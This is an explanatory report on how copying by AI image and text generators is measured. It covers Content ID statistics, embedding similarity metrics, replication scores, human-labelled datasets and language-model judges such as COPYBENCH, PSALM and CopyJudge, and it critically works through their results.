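TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives figures from YouTube's transparency report. Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, up 14 percent from 2024, for 4,454 copyright owners. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes. Among uploaders who lost and appealed, 75 percent won.

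Uploaders thus overturned about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 percent of the total. The true error rate may be higher, because many people with a wrongful claim may never dispute it. The digital-rights group EFF, criticizing one of YouTube's reports, argued that creators feel pressured not to dispute claims and fear losing their channels. Others may not bother, since copyright owners usually leave claimed videos online and choose to earn money from over 90 percent of them. If only one in 20 wrongful claims led to a successful dispute, the error rate would be about 7 percent.

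A successful dispute doesn't prove that the claim was wrong, either. The copyright owner reviews the dispute first, and YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claim expires if the owner doesn't respond within 30 days. For the second half of 2023, YouTube attributed uploaders' wins to owners who either released the claim or missed the deadline. Some owners presumably let valid claims expire because the video earned too little to justify a response.

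Few disputes get an independent decision. In 2025, 10,698 of 2.5 billion claims reached the stage at which the owner has to sue to keep the video down, and fewer than 1 percent of those (at most 106) led to a lawsuit.

Some Content ID claims are wrong even though the match is correct. In one case that YouTube describes, a news channel had included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover in a reference file. Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own. The news channel didn't own the footage, but the fingerprints matched correctly, so a better matching algorithm would not have prevented the claims.

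YouTube points out that uploaders dispute automated claims less often than claims that owners make by hand (0.42 percent versus 0.97 percent in the second half of 2023). This difference isn't good evidence that the software is more accurate than the owners, because the two kinds of claims involve different videos. Owners make manual claims on videos that the software missed, such as those with heavily altered or very brief clips, and people are more likely to disagree about those.

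The same figures include some of the copies that Content ID missed. Owners made 3,723,117 manual claims in those six months, compared with about a billion automated ones. YouTube attributes the misses partly to deliberate evasion and partly to fleeting uses of a work. It also says that the system must not search so broadly for altered copies that it begins to "sweep in similar works." The total number of misses can't be calculated from the manual claims, which include only the copies that an owner noticed and chose to claim.

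## Comparing images by embedding distance

Mirroring an image or moving its subject can prevent a perceptual hash from matching it to the original. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network computes from an image, and it can be less sensitive to such changes. Which images get similar vectors depends on the network's training.

### From a picture to a similarity score

The network passes the picture's pixel values through many layers of calculation and outputs a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list is the same length for every picture, often several hundred numbers. During training, a program adjusts the network's weights until pictures that should count as similar have vectors that point in similar directions. People usually can't tell what any single number stands for.

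Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors, a and b, agree:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Suppose a network outputs only three values, and three pictures have the vectors (2, 1, 2), (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, −1), each with a length of 3. The first two pictures have a similarity of (2 + 2 + 4) ÷ 9, or 0.89. The first and third have a similarity of (4 − 2 − 2) ÷ 9, or 0. The highest possible score is 1, for vectors that point in the same direction, and the lowest is −1.

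### Training for meaning, appearance or copying

OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), which uses CLIP to score how well people can recreate a picture with an image generator, explains that CLIP represents pictures and text in one shared space. A photograph and a painting of the same lighthouse could have the same caption, so CLIP tends to give them similar vectors. It would do the same for two photographs of the lighthouse taken by people who had never seen each other's work.

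Meta trained DINOv2 on pictures without captions. The training rewards the network for giving similar vectors to different crops of one picture, which teaches it general visual features such as shapes, textures and the parts of objects. These features are useful for many tasks, but the training doesn't define what a copy is.

SSCD, also from Meta, does have such a definition. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, count two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source. They designed SSCD to help content moderators find new uploads of pictures they had already judged. A program makes altered versions of each training picture by cropping, flipping, blurring or recoloring it, adding text or emoji, or mixing in part of another picture. Training rewards high similarity between versions of the same picture and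 low similarity between different pictures. An extra training term pushes each vector away from its nearest unrelated neighbor. In a preliminary experiment, strengthening this term improved copy detection but made the vectors less useful for recognizing what a picture showed.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues compared ten networks on ten collections of images in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022). The table shows some of their results for CLIP, SSCD and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They compared DINO's vectors piece by piece. A score of 100 means the network ranked every correct match above every wrong one.

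| Task | CLIP | DINO | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find other photographs of the same Paris landmark | 68.9 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Find the same object in a different setting | 73.2 | 50.1 | 53.5 |
| Find the source of a square pasted into another picture | 59.5 | 93.5 | 89.8 |
| Find the source of a pasted and altered object or background | 20.4 | 46.4 | 67.0 |
| Find the source of a patch around which an AI painted a new scene | 8.8 | 95.9 | 96.1 |

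CLIP was the best of the three at finding the same subject and the worst at finding reused parts of a picture. CLIP is therefore more useful for finding new drawings of Super Mario, while SSCD is better for a photographer looking for reused photographs.

SSCD also handles edited copies much better than the hashes. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested methods on 72,000 altered copies of 2,000 images. Two versions of SSCD ranked the right source first for 93 and 94 percent of the copies, compared with 58 percent for PDQ. Deciding whether a match existed was harder. With thresholds that allowed false matches for about 1 percent of unrelated images, the two versions found 73 and 76 percent of the copies, and PDQ found 50 percent.

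SSCD can give high similarity scores to images that look alike but are not copies. *MONET* (2026) used SSCD to remove duplicates from a training collection and found that SSCD largely ignores text inside a picture. Two quotation posters with the same portrait but different words scored 0.91. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) raised the threshold from the 0.6 of earlier studies to 0.85 because all embryo photographs look rather alike. SSCD may also miss a nearly identical image if small regions differ, according to *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025).

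### The replication score

Researchers often use SSCD to give an image generator a single score for copying. The practice goes back to a 2022 study by Somepalli and colleagues, which looked for generated images containing an object that also appeared, with at most minor changes, in a training image. It excluded similarity of style and meaning. Somepalli and colleagues observed that outputs with an SSCD score above 0.5 strongly resembled their closest training image and were likely to be partial copies.

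Their follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023), turned these scores into a measure of a whole set of outputs:

1. Compare each generated image with every training image, using SSCD.
2. Keep only the highest score for each generated image.
3. Sort these scores and take the 95th percentile, the value that 95 percent of them do not exceed.

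Later papers call the result the replication score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPAN*, explain that most outputs are not close to direct copies, so an average over all outputs could hide the few that are.

The 95th percentile can also hide copies. Suppose 4 percent of one model's outputs are exact copies and the rest have best matches of 0.3. Its replication score is 0.3. Suppose a second model has best matches of 0.45 for 6 percent of its outputs and 0.3 for the rest. Its score is 0.45, so it looks worse even though none of its outputs reaches the usual threshold for a copy.

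Something similar could happen with real outputs. In the 2023 study, Somepalli and colleagues ran 100,000 real user prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and searched about 400 million training images for matches. About 1,200 outputs, or 1.2 percent, scored above 0.5. If all 1,200 had been perfect copies, the 95th percentile would have been the same. The 1.2 percent is uncertain because the search covered only about 40 percent of the training data, so it probably missed copies, and because some of the matches were false ones between pictures with simple textures.

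*SolidMark* (2025) discusses two alternatives. The maximum score depends too much on a single unusual output. Counting the outputs above a threshold works better, but *SolidMark* recommends reporting counts at several thresholds because a conclusion can depend on the choice of threshold.

A replication score also needs a baseline, because real pictures in the same collection resemble one another. Somepalli and colleagues calculated this baseline by scoring a training collection against itself. On a collection with ten object classes, a model trained without repeated images scored below the baseline.

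Percentage changes are also easy to misread. Xu and colleagues report that their training method reduces replication by 28.78 percent on average, but this figure measures the fall in the 95th percentile of similarity scores, not in the number of copies.

### D-Rep's 40,000 human labels

In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues had no labeled collection that matched their definition of replication, so they tested the networks on artificial composites and existing photo collections. Wang, Sun and colleagues later built a large labeled collection, D-Rep, described in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models* (2024). They found real users' prompts that closely resembled the titles of pictures in LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images. They gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and paired its outputs with those pictures.

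Ten trained labelers each received 4,000 of the resulting 40,000 pairs. They rated how much the generated image replicated the existing one on a six-level scale, from 0 for no replication to 5 for total replication. Each labeler put the roughly 600 pairs they were unsure about in a shared pool, where a vote decided the level.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs | 15.9% | 15.9% | 18.1% | 25.5% | 17.6% | 6.9% |

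About 34,000 pairs have a label from only one person, so it is unknown how often a second labeler would have disagreed. This makes it hard to know how well even a perfect metric could do. The 15 percent that went to a vote suggest that difficult pairs were common.

Wang and colleagues used 36,000 pairs for training and tested a range of models on the other 4,000. They also trained their own network on the labels. Some of their comparison versions trained directly on the evaluation scores, which games those scores. The table adds a typical error alongside each of their correlations, calculated by assuming that the test pairs have the same mix of levels as the whole collection.

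| Method | Correlation with human labels | Typical error, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average level | – | 1.51 |
| SSCD | 0.291 | 1.44 |
| CLIP | 0.368 | 1.40 |
| DINOv2 | 0.390 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4V | 0.473 | 1.33 |
| Network trained on the labels | 0.563 | 1.24 |

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, to compare images directly, without vectors. They showed it both pictures and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 1. Later systems such as CopyJudge develop this approach further. GPT-4V was the best of the ready-made models, but using it to compare one image with a million others would have cost about $7,800.

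### What a correlation means for one decision

The typical error comes from this formula:

typical error = spread of the labels × √(1 − correlation²)

The spread is their standard deviation, 1.51 levels. The formula gives the error from converting each score into a level with the best-fitting straight line. With SSCD, this error is only slightly smaller than the error from always guessing the average level.

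The scores also rank pairs unreliably. If scores and labels roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.291 means that the more heavily replicated of two pairs gets the higher score about 59 percent of the time. For the network trained on the labels, the figure is about 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These correlations may be enough to show a difference between averages over thousands of images, but they are too weak to support a decision about a single image.

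In some of the paper's examples, SSCD scored four pairs at the highest level of replication between 0.04 and 0.16, but scored a pair with no replication at 0.23. CLIP's scores were higher throughout. It scored one pair with no replication at 0.78 and two pairs with total replication at 0.63 and 0.68. *Safer Prompts* (2025) treats a CLIP similarity of 0.85 as a sign of high infringement risk, a threshold that would miss both pairs with total replication.

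Wang and colleagues also confirmed by hand that 100 pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were at the highest level of replication. The pairs' average SSCD score was 0.12, far below the 0.5 threshold that Somepalli and colleagues used. A low replication score is therefore weak evidence that a model rarely produces recognizable copies.

SSCD could still be good at its original task despite the low correlation. Pizzi and colleagues trained it to recognize the same picture after editing, while D-Rep's labelers could give a high replication level to a newly generated picture with similar content. A metric that correctly identified edited copies and nothing else would also correlate poorly with D-Rep's labels.

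D-Rep's labels record visual replication, not infringement, and Wang and colleagues explicitly leave the legal question aside. The replications their network found include a full-body picture of Groot, a Marvel character, matched with a picture of his face, and a picture of moai, the stone figures of Easter Island, matched with a picture of differently placed ones. Copyright may protect Groot, but nobody owns the copyright in the ancient statues, although a particular photograph of them can have thin protection. The labels don't establish derivation either, because the labelers judged how alike two pictures were and could not see what the image generator had learned from each.

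The choice of metric can greatly change an estimate of copying. Wang and colleagues used their network to compare outputs from six image generators with about 12 million pictures, and counted a best match at level 4 or 5 as replication. By this standard, between 10.9 and 20.2 percent of the outputs were replications, whereas Somepalli and colleagues found 1.2 percent with SSCD. The studies used different generators and collections, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The higher figures also depend on a network whose correlation with the labels was 0.563, and searching 12 million pictures gives it many chances to find a false match. Its known mistakes include matching pictures that share only grass, helmets or buildings.

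### Pictures copied in part

Representing a whole picture with one vector can miss copying when an output combines several sources. Somepalli and colleagues give the example of a generated image with a car from one picture and a tree from another. If its vector were very close to the vectors of both sources, those two vectors would have to be close to each other, even though the source pictures share nothing.

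If two sources have a similarity of 0, the geometry of the embeddings prevents an output from scoring above 0.71 with both. A collage of five pictures that all have a similarity of 0 with one another can't score above 0.45 with all five, so at least one source would fall below a threshold of 0.5. This is why Somepalli and colleagues also tried splitting each vector into pieces and keeping the score of the best-matching piece.

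De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, tested partial copying with known amounts of reuse. Using 100 well-known still images, such as paintings and album covers, they made pairs in which a picture was an exact copy, shared half or a quarter of its patches with the source, or was unrelated to it. They compared SSCD and Wang and colleagues' network with a measure of their own:

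1. Divide each picture into a grid of 16 patches.
2. Compute an embedding for each patch with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.
3. Count a patch of the output as reused if its similarity to any patch of the source is above 0.6.
4. Report the share of reused patches.

The average results were 0.97 for exact copies, 0.51 for half copies, 0.27 for quarter copies and 0.02 for unrelated pictures. The scores from SSCD and from the network by Wang and colleagues varied more for the half and quarter copies, so they were a less reliable guide to how much of the picture was reused.

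This test suits the patch measure because the researchers made the partial copies by transferring patches. The results might be much less clear for a generator that redraws an object at a different size. The measure also weights every patch equally, so four patches of blue sky count as much as four showing a character's face, although the face is far more likely to be protected expression.

The two kinds of measure disagreed on generated images too. Among images that Wang and colleagues' network placed at its highest level, the share of reused patches ranged from 0.04 to 0.93. A low share could mean that the network was wrong, or that the generator had redrawn something recognizable. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's overall score rewards recognizable redrawing, since they want models to evoke famous images without reproducing them. A new drawing of Mario could score well and still infringe.

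People can often see partial copies that automated measures miss. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) studied outputs that reused parts of online product pictures, such as a model's pose or the room around a rug. One output combined a tattoo from one photograph with hair from another. The researchers showed 70 volunteers a source and two generated images, and asked which appeared to contain copied elements, with "both" and "none" as options. Across 56 sources, the answers supported the researchers' own identification of copies. An automated comparison of edges had frequently failed to flag images that people found clearly copied. The participants were looking for copying, though, so they may have found more of it than an ordinary viewer would.

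### Newer detectors

Recent detectors try to combine the strengths of several networks. Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, merge features from patches, CLIP and a network that captures texture. They report that the merged score fits human judgment better than most current metrics. But their evaluation set is small. It has about 1,200 pairs, and only about 25 are exact or nearly exact copies. Another 200 or so are "style" copies, which share an overall look but differ in their objects or shapes. Copyright does not protect style, so a detector that finds more of these pairs could be worse at finding infringement. The researchers also describe choosing the threshold of 0.938 with their in-house test set, which would make the results look better than they would be on new images.

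Many other evaluations use labels that don't come from viewers. *Dare to Plagiarize?* (Zhou and Kong, 2025) used DINOv2 to detect plagiarized versions of paintings made by an AI system. DINOv2 classified paintings as plagiarized or not with 97.2 percent accuracy, but its average precision at retrieving the matching originals was only 29.0 percent. Additional training raised average precision by 12 points but lowered accuracy to 92.7 percent. A detector like this might correctly flag a painting but retrieve the wrong original, which would be little help to someone who has to compare the painting with its source.

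*Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) labels its videos by whether the researchers generated them from copyrighted or non-copyrighted concepts. Its detector flags a video when its similarity to the nearest reference image is at least 0.77. The paper describes a flag as a signal for human or legal review, not a finding of infringement.

Training a metric on human judgments probably makes it agree better with people, as the D-Rep results suggest. DreamSim (2023), another similarity metric, was also trained on human judgments of images. But *CLPIPS* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that such metrics still don't reproduce people's judgments for particular tasks or individual users. Some researchers use human evaluators instead. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) does so in a test for copied characters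 because distance metrics had missed obvious cases.

### Comparing whole collections

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, propose comparing collections of works instead of pairs. They argue that originality is about how a work relates to a large body of other work. They add that a generator can produce endless outputs, so a list of similar pairs may be weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

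Their test takes a sample from each collection, computes embeddings and measures the difference between the groups. In simplified form, the measure is:

difference = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If both groups came from the same process, the three averages would be about equal and the difference would be near zero. With averages of 0.6 and 0.7 within the groups and 0.5 between them, the difference is 0.3. To check whether chance could explain this, a program repeatedly shuffles the works between the groups and recalculates the difference. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the original.

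The test often needed only 5 to 10 images from each group. It distinguished AI-generated art from human art, even though people in an earlier study could tell them apart only about 58 percent of the time. Mukherjee and Chang take this as evidence that image generators do not merely reproduce their training data.

That conclusion goes further than the test can support. A generator that produced only copies of one painting would also differ sharply from human art as a whole, so it would pass as distinct. A generator that copied a picture once in every 1,000 outputs would barely change the averages. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a model may still memorize some works in rare cases. Their test may help show whether a generator's usual output differs from an artist's body of work, but the p-value would be the same whether any one disputed picture was new or an exact copy.

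## Using an AI model to judge copied plots, characters and designs

When GPT-4.1 retold the opening scene of *A Game of Thrones*, the retelling scored zero on near-verbatim recall because its wording was new. An embedding might place the retelling near the original, but a single distance can't show which events or characters the two share. Researchers have started using language models as judges to look for these similarities in large numbers of outputs. A language model can answer written questions, such as whether a story contains a particular event, and some can answer similar questions about pictures.

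### Counting shared events and characters

In 2024, Chen and colleagues included an early test of this kind in COPYBENCH. It covers 118 novels still under copyright and has five steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts about 20 important events and the characters' names from a study guide's summary of the novel.
2. The model under test receives a story opening based on one of the first five events, with instructions to write an original story.
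3. A second language model, Flan-T5-XL, checks whether each event on the list occurs in the story.
4. A program searches the story for the characters' names, leaving out any character whose name was in the prompt.
5. The story counts as copying events if more than five match, and as copying characters if more than three do.

| Model | Literal copying | Copied events | Copied characters |
|---|---|---|---|
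| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo did less literal copying than GPT-3.5 Turbo but copied more events and characters, so a developer who tracked only literal copying would have concluded that the newer model copied less. The first column isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from a separate test in which the models continued passages from 16 books. The rates also don't measure how often ordinary users receive copied plots, since every prompt supplied a piece of the plot.

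To check the automatic counts, annotators read 82 of the stories and marked which events and characters each contained. For characters, the program's F1 was 0.94 (the paper's text gives 0.96, which is the accuracy in its results table). For events, F1 was 0.76, with recall of 0.87 but precision of only 0.68, so the annotators did not find about a third of the events Flan-T5-XL reported.

The threshold of five partly protects against these mistakes. The published figures imply that Flan-T5-XL wrongly reported about one in ten of the absent events. At that rate, it would report an average of about two of 19 events in a story that took nothing from the book. But Chen and colleagues chose the 82 stories to cover the whole range of event scores, so the error rates might differ in a typical batch of outputs, where few stories share many events with the book.

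Name matching finds names accurately but can misjudge whether characters were copied. It would count a story about four friends called Arthur, Tom, Jack and Bob as copying characters from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, because all four names are on that novel's list, and it would give a score of zero to a retelling that renamed everyone.

The thresholds can also miss an obvious retelling. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama 2 model wrote that Atticus defends Tom in a hostile town, that the jury finds Tom guilty, and that Tom dies while trying to escape from prison. Anyone who knows *To Kill a Mockingbird* would recognize the plot. The automatic count was four events and no characters, because the prompt had already named the main characters, so the output fell below both thresholds. Chen and colleagues asked the annotators only whether listed events and characters were present. They did not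 test how many shared events it takes for readers to call a story a copy.

### Grading ten aspects of a text

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* introduces PSALM, a set of ten evaluators based on EU copyright doctrine that grade similarity instead of counting matches. Six compare writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes, and world-building. The other four assess whether the later text might qualify as parody, pastiche or quotation, and whether the two texts rely on stock elements.

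Each evaluator breaks its question into smaller ones. For characters, a language model compares traits, development, relationships, background, behavior and role in the story. The same model then combines its answers using the researchers' weights and chooses one of five verdicts, from "clearly different" (0) to "identical or near-identical" (1). Traits, development and relationships count most, and role counts least because nobody owns the idea of a mentor or a villain. The researchers used case law and literary theory to guide their choice of weights, but did not fit the weights to any decided cases.

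To test the evaluators, the researchers wrote five pairs of texts for each one, ranging from different to identical, and had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, score every pair five times. About 95 percent of the scores were within 0.1 of the intended score, and the average error was 0.037. These results are good, but the 250 scores come from only 50 pairs, and the same people wrote both the pairs and the judging instructions.

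Most of the errors were between neighboring grades, such as "very similar" and "moderately similar." Characters and pastiche were the hardest to grade, and the paper concludes that PSALM is more reliable for very high or very low similarity than for borderline cases. Developers would most want help with borderline cases. The paper calls its validation "evidence of measurement stability, not of legal validity" and says that legal validity would require cases labeled by experts. It also doesn't compare PSALM's grades with those of ordinary readers. AIStorySimilarity, an earlier system it cites, did have such a comparison, and its plot and character scores correlated with human annotations at 0.72 to 0.85.

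The paper's main experiment trained a small Llama model on about 500 passages from old Dutch books, translated into modern Dutch and English. After training, PSALM's scores for style and content rose to nearly 1, but so did the measures of shared wording. The model was mostly repeating its training text, which a simple text comparison would have caught, so the experiment provides little evidence about non-literal copying.

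A second round of training, meant to make the model forget some of the passages, is more informative. It eliminated exact matches with those passages, but scores for style and narrative voice fell only to about 0.25 to 0.35. Before training on any of the books, the original model had averaged 0.18 on these two aspects in English. The paper attributes the remaining gap to stylistic copying that measures of shared wording would miss. That may be right, but the gap could also come from the prompts. The original model received vaguer ones, and a prompt that describes a scene in detail should produce a more similar scene whether or not the model has memorized the book.

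PSALM's designers based it on EU doctrine, so its scores also need careful interpretation under other countries' laws. It treats similar writing style as a sign of infringement, but American copyright does not protect style. It reports a separate score for stock elements but does not remove them before comparing the rest.

### CopyJudge, step by step

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, put filtration before the comparison. Their system compares a generated picture with a known one, following a test that an American appeals court set out for software in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). The court separated a program into levels of abstraction, filtered out what copyright did not protect, and compared what was left. CopyJudge uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can take pictures as input, for every step:

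1. Abstraction: GPT-4o describes the composition, themes, colors, textures and distinctive elements of both pictures.
2. Filtration: it receives these descriptions, with instructions to identify elements that are probably unprotected, such as generic concepts and common patterns, and to list the original elements that remain.
3. Debate: three copies of GPT-4o receive the pictures, the filtered lists and some example pairs that people have scored. Each returns a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence level and a reason. Each then receives the others' answers and may change its score. This continues until the three scores are close together or five rounds have passed.
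4. Final score: another copy of GPT-4o combines the answers into one score, and the system reports infringement if that score is above a threshold.

The researchers tested CopyJudge on the 4,000 test pairs from D-Rep, the collection that people had labeled for visual replication, and counted levels 4 and 5 as infringement. They also made two small sets, one of ten cartoon characters and one of ten famous artworks. For each character or artwork, they chose one infringing and one non-infringing picture from each of three image generators, so each set had 30 infringing and 30 non-infringing pictures.

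The table gives each method's accuracy and F1 on the three sets, all out of 100. The last two rows, which are not from the paper, give the calculated scores for two programs that don't use the pictures, one flagging every pair as infringing and the other flagging none.

| Method | Accuracy, D-Rep | Accuracy, cartoons | Accuracy, artworks | F1, D-Rep | F1, cartoons | F1, artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
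| Pixel differences | 27.42 | 51.67 | 50.00 | 42.32 | 67.42 | 66.67 |
| LPIPS | 26.85 | 56.67 | 66.67 | 42.29 | 68.29 | 67.74 |
| SSCD | 43.65 | 58.33 | 90.00 | 44.37 | 70.59 | 90.32 |
| RLCP | 27.02 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 42.23 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| Network trained on D-Rep's labels | 79.90 | 61.67 | 81.67 | 57.10 | 71.60 | 80.70 |
| CopyJudge | 75.67 | 91.67 | 93.33 | 51.04 | 90.91 | 92.86 |
| *Flag everything* | about 26.8 | 50.00 | 50.00 | about 42.3 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
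| *Flag nothing* | about 73.2 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(LPIPS is a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look, and RLCP combines a score for meaning with one for appearance.)

### Comparing the results with doing nothing

Half the pictures in each small set are infringing, so a program that flagged every picture would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.67%. RLCP has exactly the same F1 on both sets, and pixel differences have it on the artworks, so in these cases neither method scores better than flagging everything.

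These rows result from how Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds. For each method they picked the threshold with the highest F1, and when a method can't separate the two kinds of picture, that threshold usually flags nearly everything. Three methods therefore have an accuracy of only about 27 percent on D-Rep. With a high enough threshold, each could have flagged nothing and been right about 73 percent of the time, although its F1 would have been zero. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of pictures for choosing thresholds, so all the scores, including CopyJudge's, are probably somewhat too high.

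CopyJudge's accuracy of 75.67 percent on D-Rep looks much weaker when compared with the last row of the table. The paper does not give the share of test pairs that counted as infringing, but its accuracy and F1 figures imply about 26.8 percent, so a program that flagged nothing would be right about 73.2 percent of the time. In D-Rep as a whole, 24.5 percent of pairs are at level 4 or 5, so the same program would be right 75.5 percent of the time. CopyJudge is at most two or three percentage points more accurate than that program.

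Accuracy alone is unfair to CopyJudge, though, because a program that flags nothing catches no copies. The published scores make it possible to work out roughly what happened to the 4,000 pairs:

| | CopyJudge flags it | CopyJudge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People put it at level 4 or 5 | 507 | 565 | 1,072 |
| People put it at level 3 or below | 408 | 2,520 | 2,928 |
| Total | 915 | 3,085 | 4,000 |

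CopyJudge caught about 47 percent of the copies, and about 55 percent of its flags were correct. Cohen's kappa between CopyJudge and the labels was about 0.35, so it clearly detected some of what the labelers saw, but it would be a poor basis for blocking a picture or accusing anyone of copying. The network trained on D-Rep's labels did better, with a kappa of about 0.44.

On the small sets, CopyJudge's scores correspond to catching 25 of the 30 infringing cartoon pictures and 26 of the 30 infringing artworks, with no false alarms. The trained network was only 61.67 percent accurate on the cartoons, which supports the researchers' argument that a general model handles unfamiliar kinds of copying better. The evidence is weaker for artworks, where SSCD judged 54 of the 60 pictures correctly and CopyJudge judged 56 correctly.

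Liu and colleagues picked these pictures by hand, one infringing and one non-infringing for each generator, and may have left out doubtful cases. D-Rep, by contrast, includes many pairs in the middle of the scale. The small sets also use very famous subjects. GPT-4o was presumably trained on many pictures of Mickey Mouse and the *Mona Lisa*, and it might do worse on the work of a little-known illustrator.

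### Whether the filtration works

CopyJudge's test sets can't show whether its filtration step removes the right things. Most of the ten artworks, among them the *Mona Lisa* and *The Birth of Venus*, are too old for copyright. A system that filtered out everything unprotected would find no infringement in a copy of the *Mona Lisa*, and that answer would count as an error. D-Rep has a similar problem, because its labelers judged visual replication. If two pictures were alike only in unprotected ways, correct filtration would lower CopyJudge's score for the pair and reduce its agreement with the labels.

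With that caution, the researchers did measure how much each step helped, using 200 pairs from D-Rep and five runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 73.70 | 42.44 |
| With debate | 75.00 | 43.48 |
| With abstraction and filtration | 76.50 | 44.79 |
| With scored examples | 76.50 | 48.35 |
| With all three | 78.50 | 51.70 |

Of the three additions, the scored examples raised F1 the most, and only they show GPT-4o how D-Rep's labelers used their scale. If the 200 pairs had the same share of copies as the full test set, GPT-4o without the additions was about as accurate as flagging no pairs and had about the same F1 as flagging every pair. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better on its own.

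CopyJudge's full procedure takes about 89 seconds per pair, mostly for the debate, compared with 12 seconds for a single request to GPT-4o. Checking one picture against a million others, one pair at a time, would take almost three years, so a faster metric would have to select a few candidates first. CopyJudge could not recover any copies that the faster metric missed.

One advantage of a language model is that it gives a reason for its score that a person can check, but the reason doesn't always fit the score. In one of the paper's failure cases, two pictures showed colorful streets with similar buildings. People rated the pair at level 1, while CopyJudge rated it at 4, which counts as infringement. Yet CopyJudge's explanation described the streets as a common cultural scene and gave this as a reason infringement was less likely.

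### Measuring how generic an element is

Some researchers try to measure how common an element is instead of asking a model what copyright protects. In *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal*, Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues (2024) argue that an element a model readily produces is probably generic and deserves little protection, because generative models tend to reproduce whatever is frequent in their training data.

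In one demonstration, they covered the dog in a photograph of a dog on a bench and had Stable Diffusion fill the gap. It produced an empty bench, which is what most pictures of benches show. When they covered the apple in front of the man's face in René Magritte's painting *The Son of Man*, the model filled in a face. The bench would count as generic and the apple as original, which seems right.

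They also tested GPT-2, an early language model, on the beginnings of some idioms. After "put words in someone's," it gave "mouth" a probability of 0.74, but after "play it by," it ranked "yourself" first, at 0.37, instead of "ear." A filter based on GPT-2's predictions could therefore treat an ordinary idiom like "play it by ear" as original.

The opposite mistake, treating original writing as generic, would matter more to authors. Llama 3.1 70B can complete most of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from short prompts, so the novel's sentences would look generic by this measure. But they are common because many people have copied one author, unlike stock expressions, which many authors use. Hacohen and colleagues recognize part of this problem, saying that the training data must reflect the surrounding culture and that developers might need to remove duplicates and pirated works. Removing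 exact duplicates would still leave quotations, fan fiction and other derivatives. The researchers offer the measure as evidence for courts to weigh, not as a way to decide cases.

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling GenAI Copyright Issues*, turn a related idea into a formula. To measure the originality of a picture c, they choose a prompt, generate n pictures (y₁ to yₙ) from it, and average their distances from c:

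originality of c = (distance from c to y₁ + … + distance from c to yₙ) ÷ n

The distance between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, from either CLIP or DINOv2. If a picture has similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with three generated pictures, the distances are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and its originality is 0.4.

Chiba-Okabe and Su tried this with pictures of Mario and Winnie the Pooh, using five prompts for each. Mario's originality score was higher with the prompt "a mustachioed character" than with a description of his red hat, blue overalls and white gloves, because the detailed prompt made the generator draw figures that looked more like him. The researchers made the score depend on the prompt deliberately, so that Mickey Mouse, for example, is compared with ordinary drawings of mice. But Nintendo's lawyers would choose the vague prompt and their opponents the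 detailed one, and the formula provides no way to decide which is right. Choosing the prompt means deciding where the idea of a character ends and its expression begins, a boundary Judge Hand thought nobody could fix.

Chiba-Okabe and Su also report that the estimate can fail if the generator badly misrepresents what exists. A generator trained on so many images of Mario that it drew him whenever someone asked for a plumber would make him look unoriginal. Even with a perfect generator, the formula measures how unusual a whole picture is, while American copyright law does not require a work to be novel. The formula also doesn't list the elements that a court should set aside. Neither group compared its measure with courts' decisions about what is generic, which would be the most useful next test.

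### When nobody supplies the source

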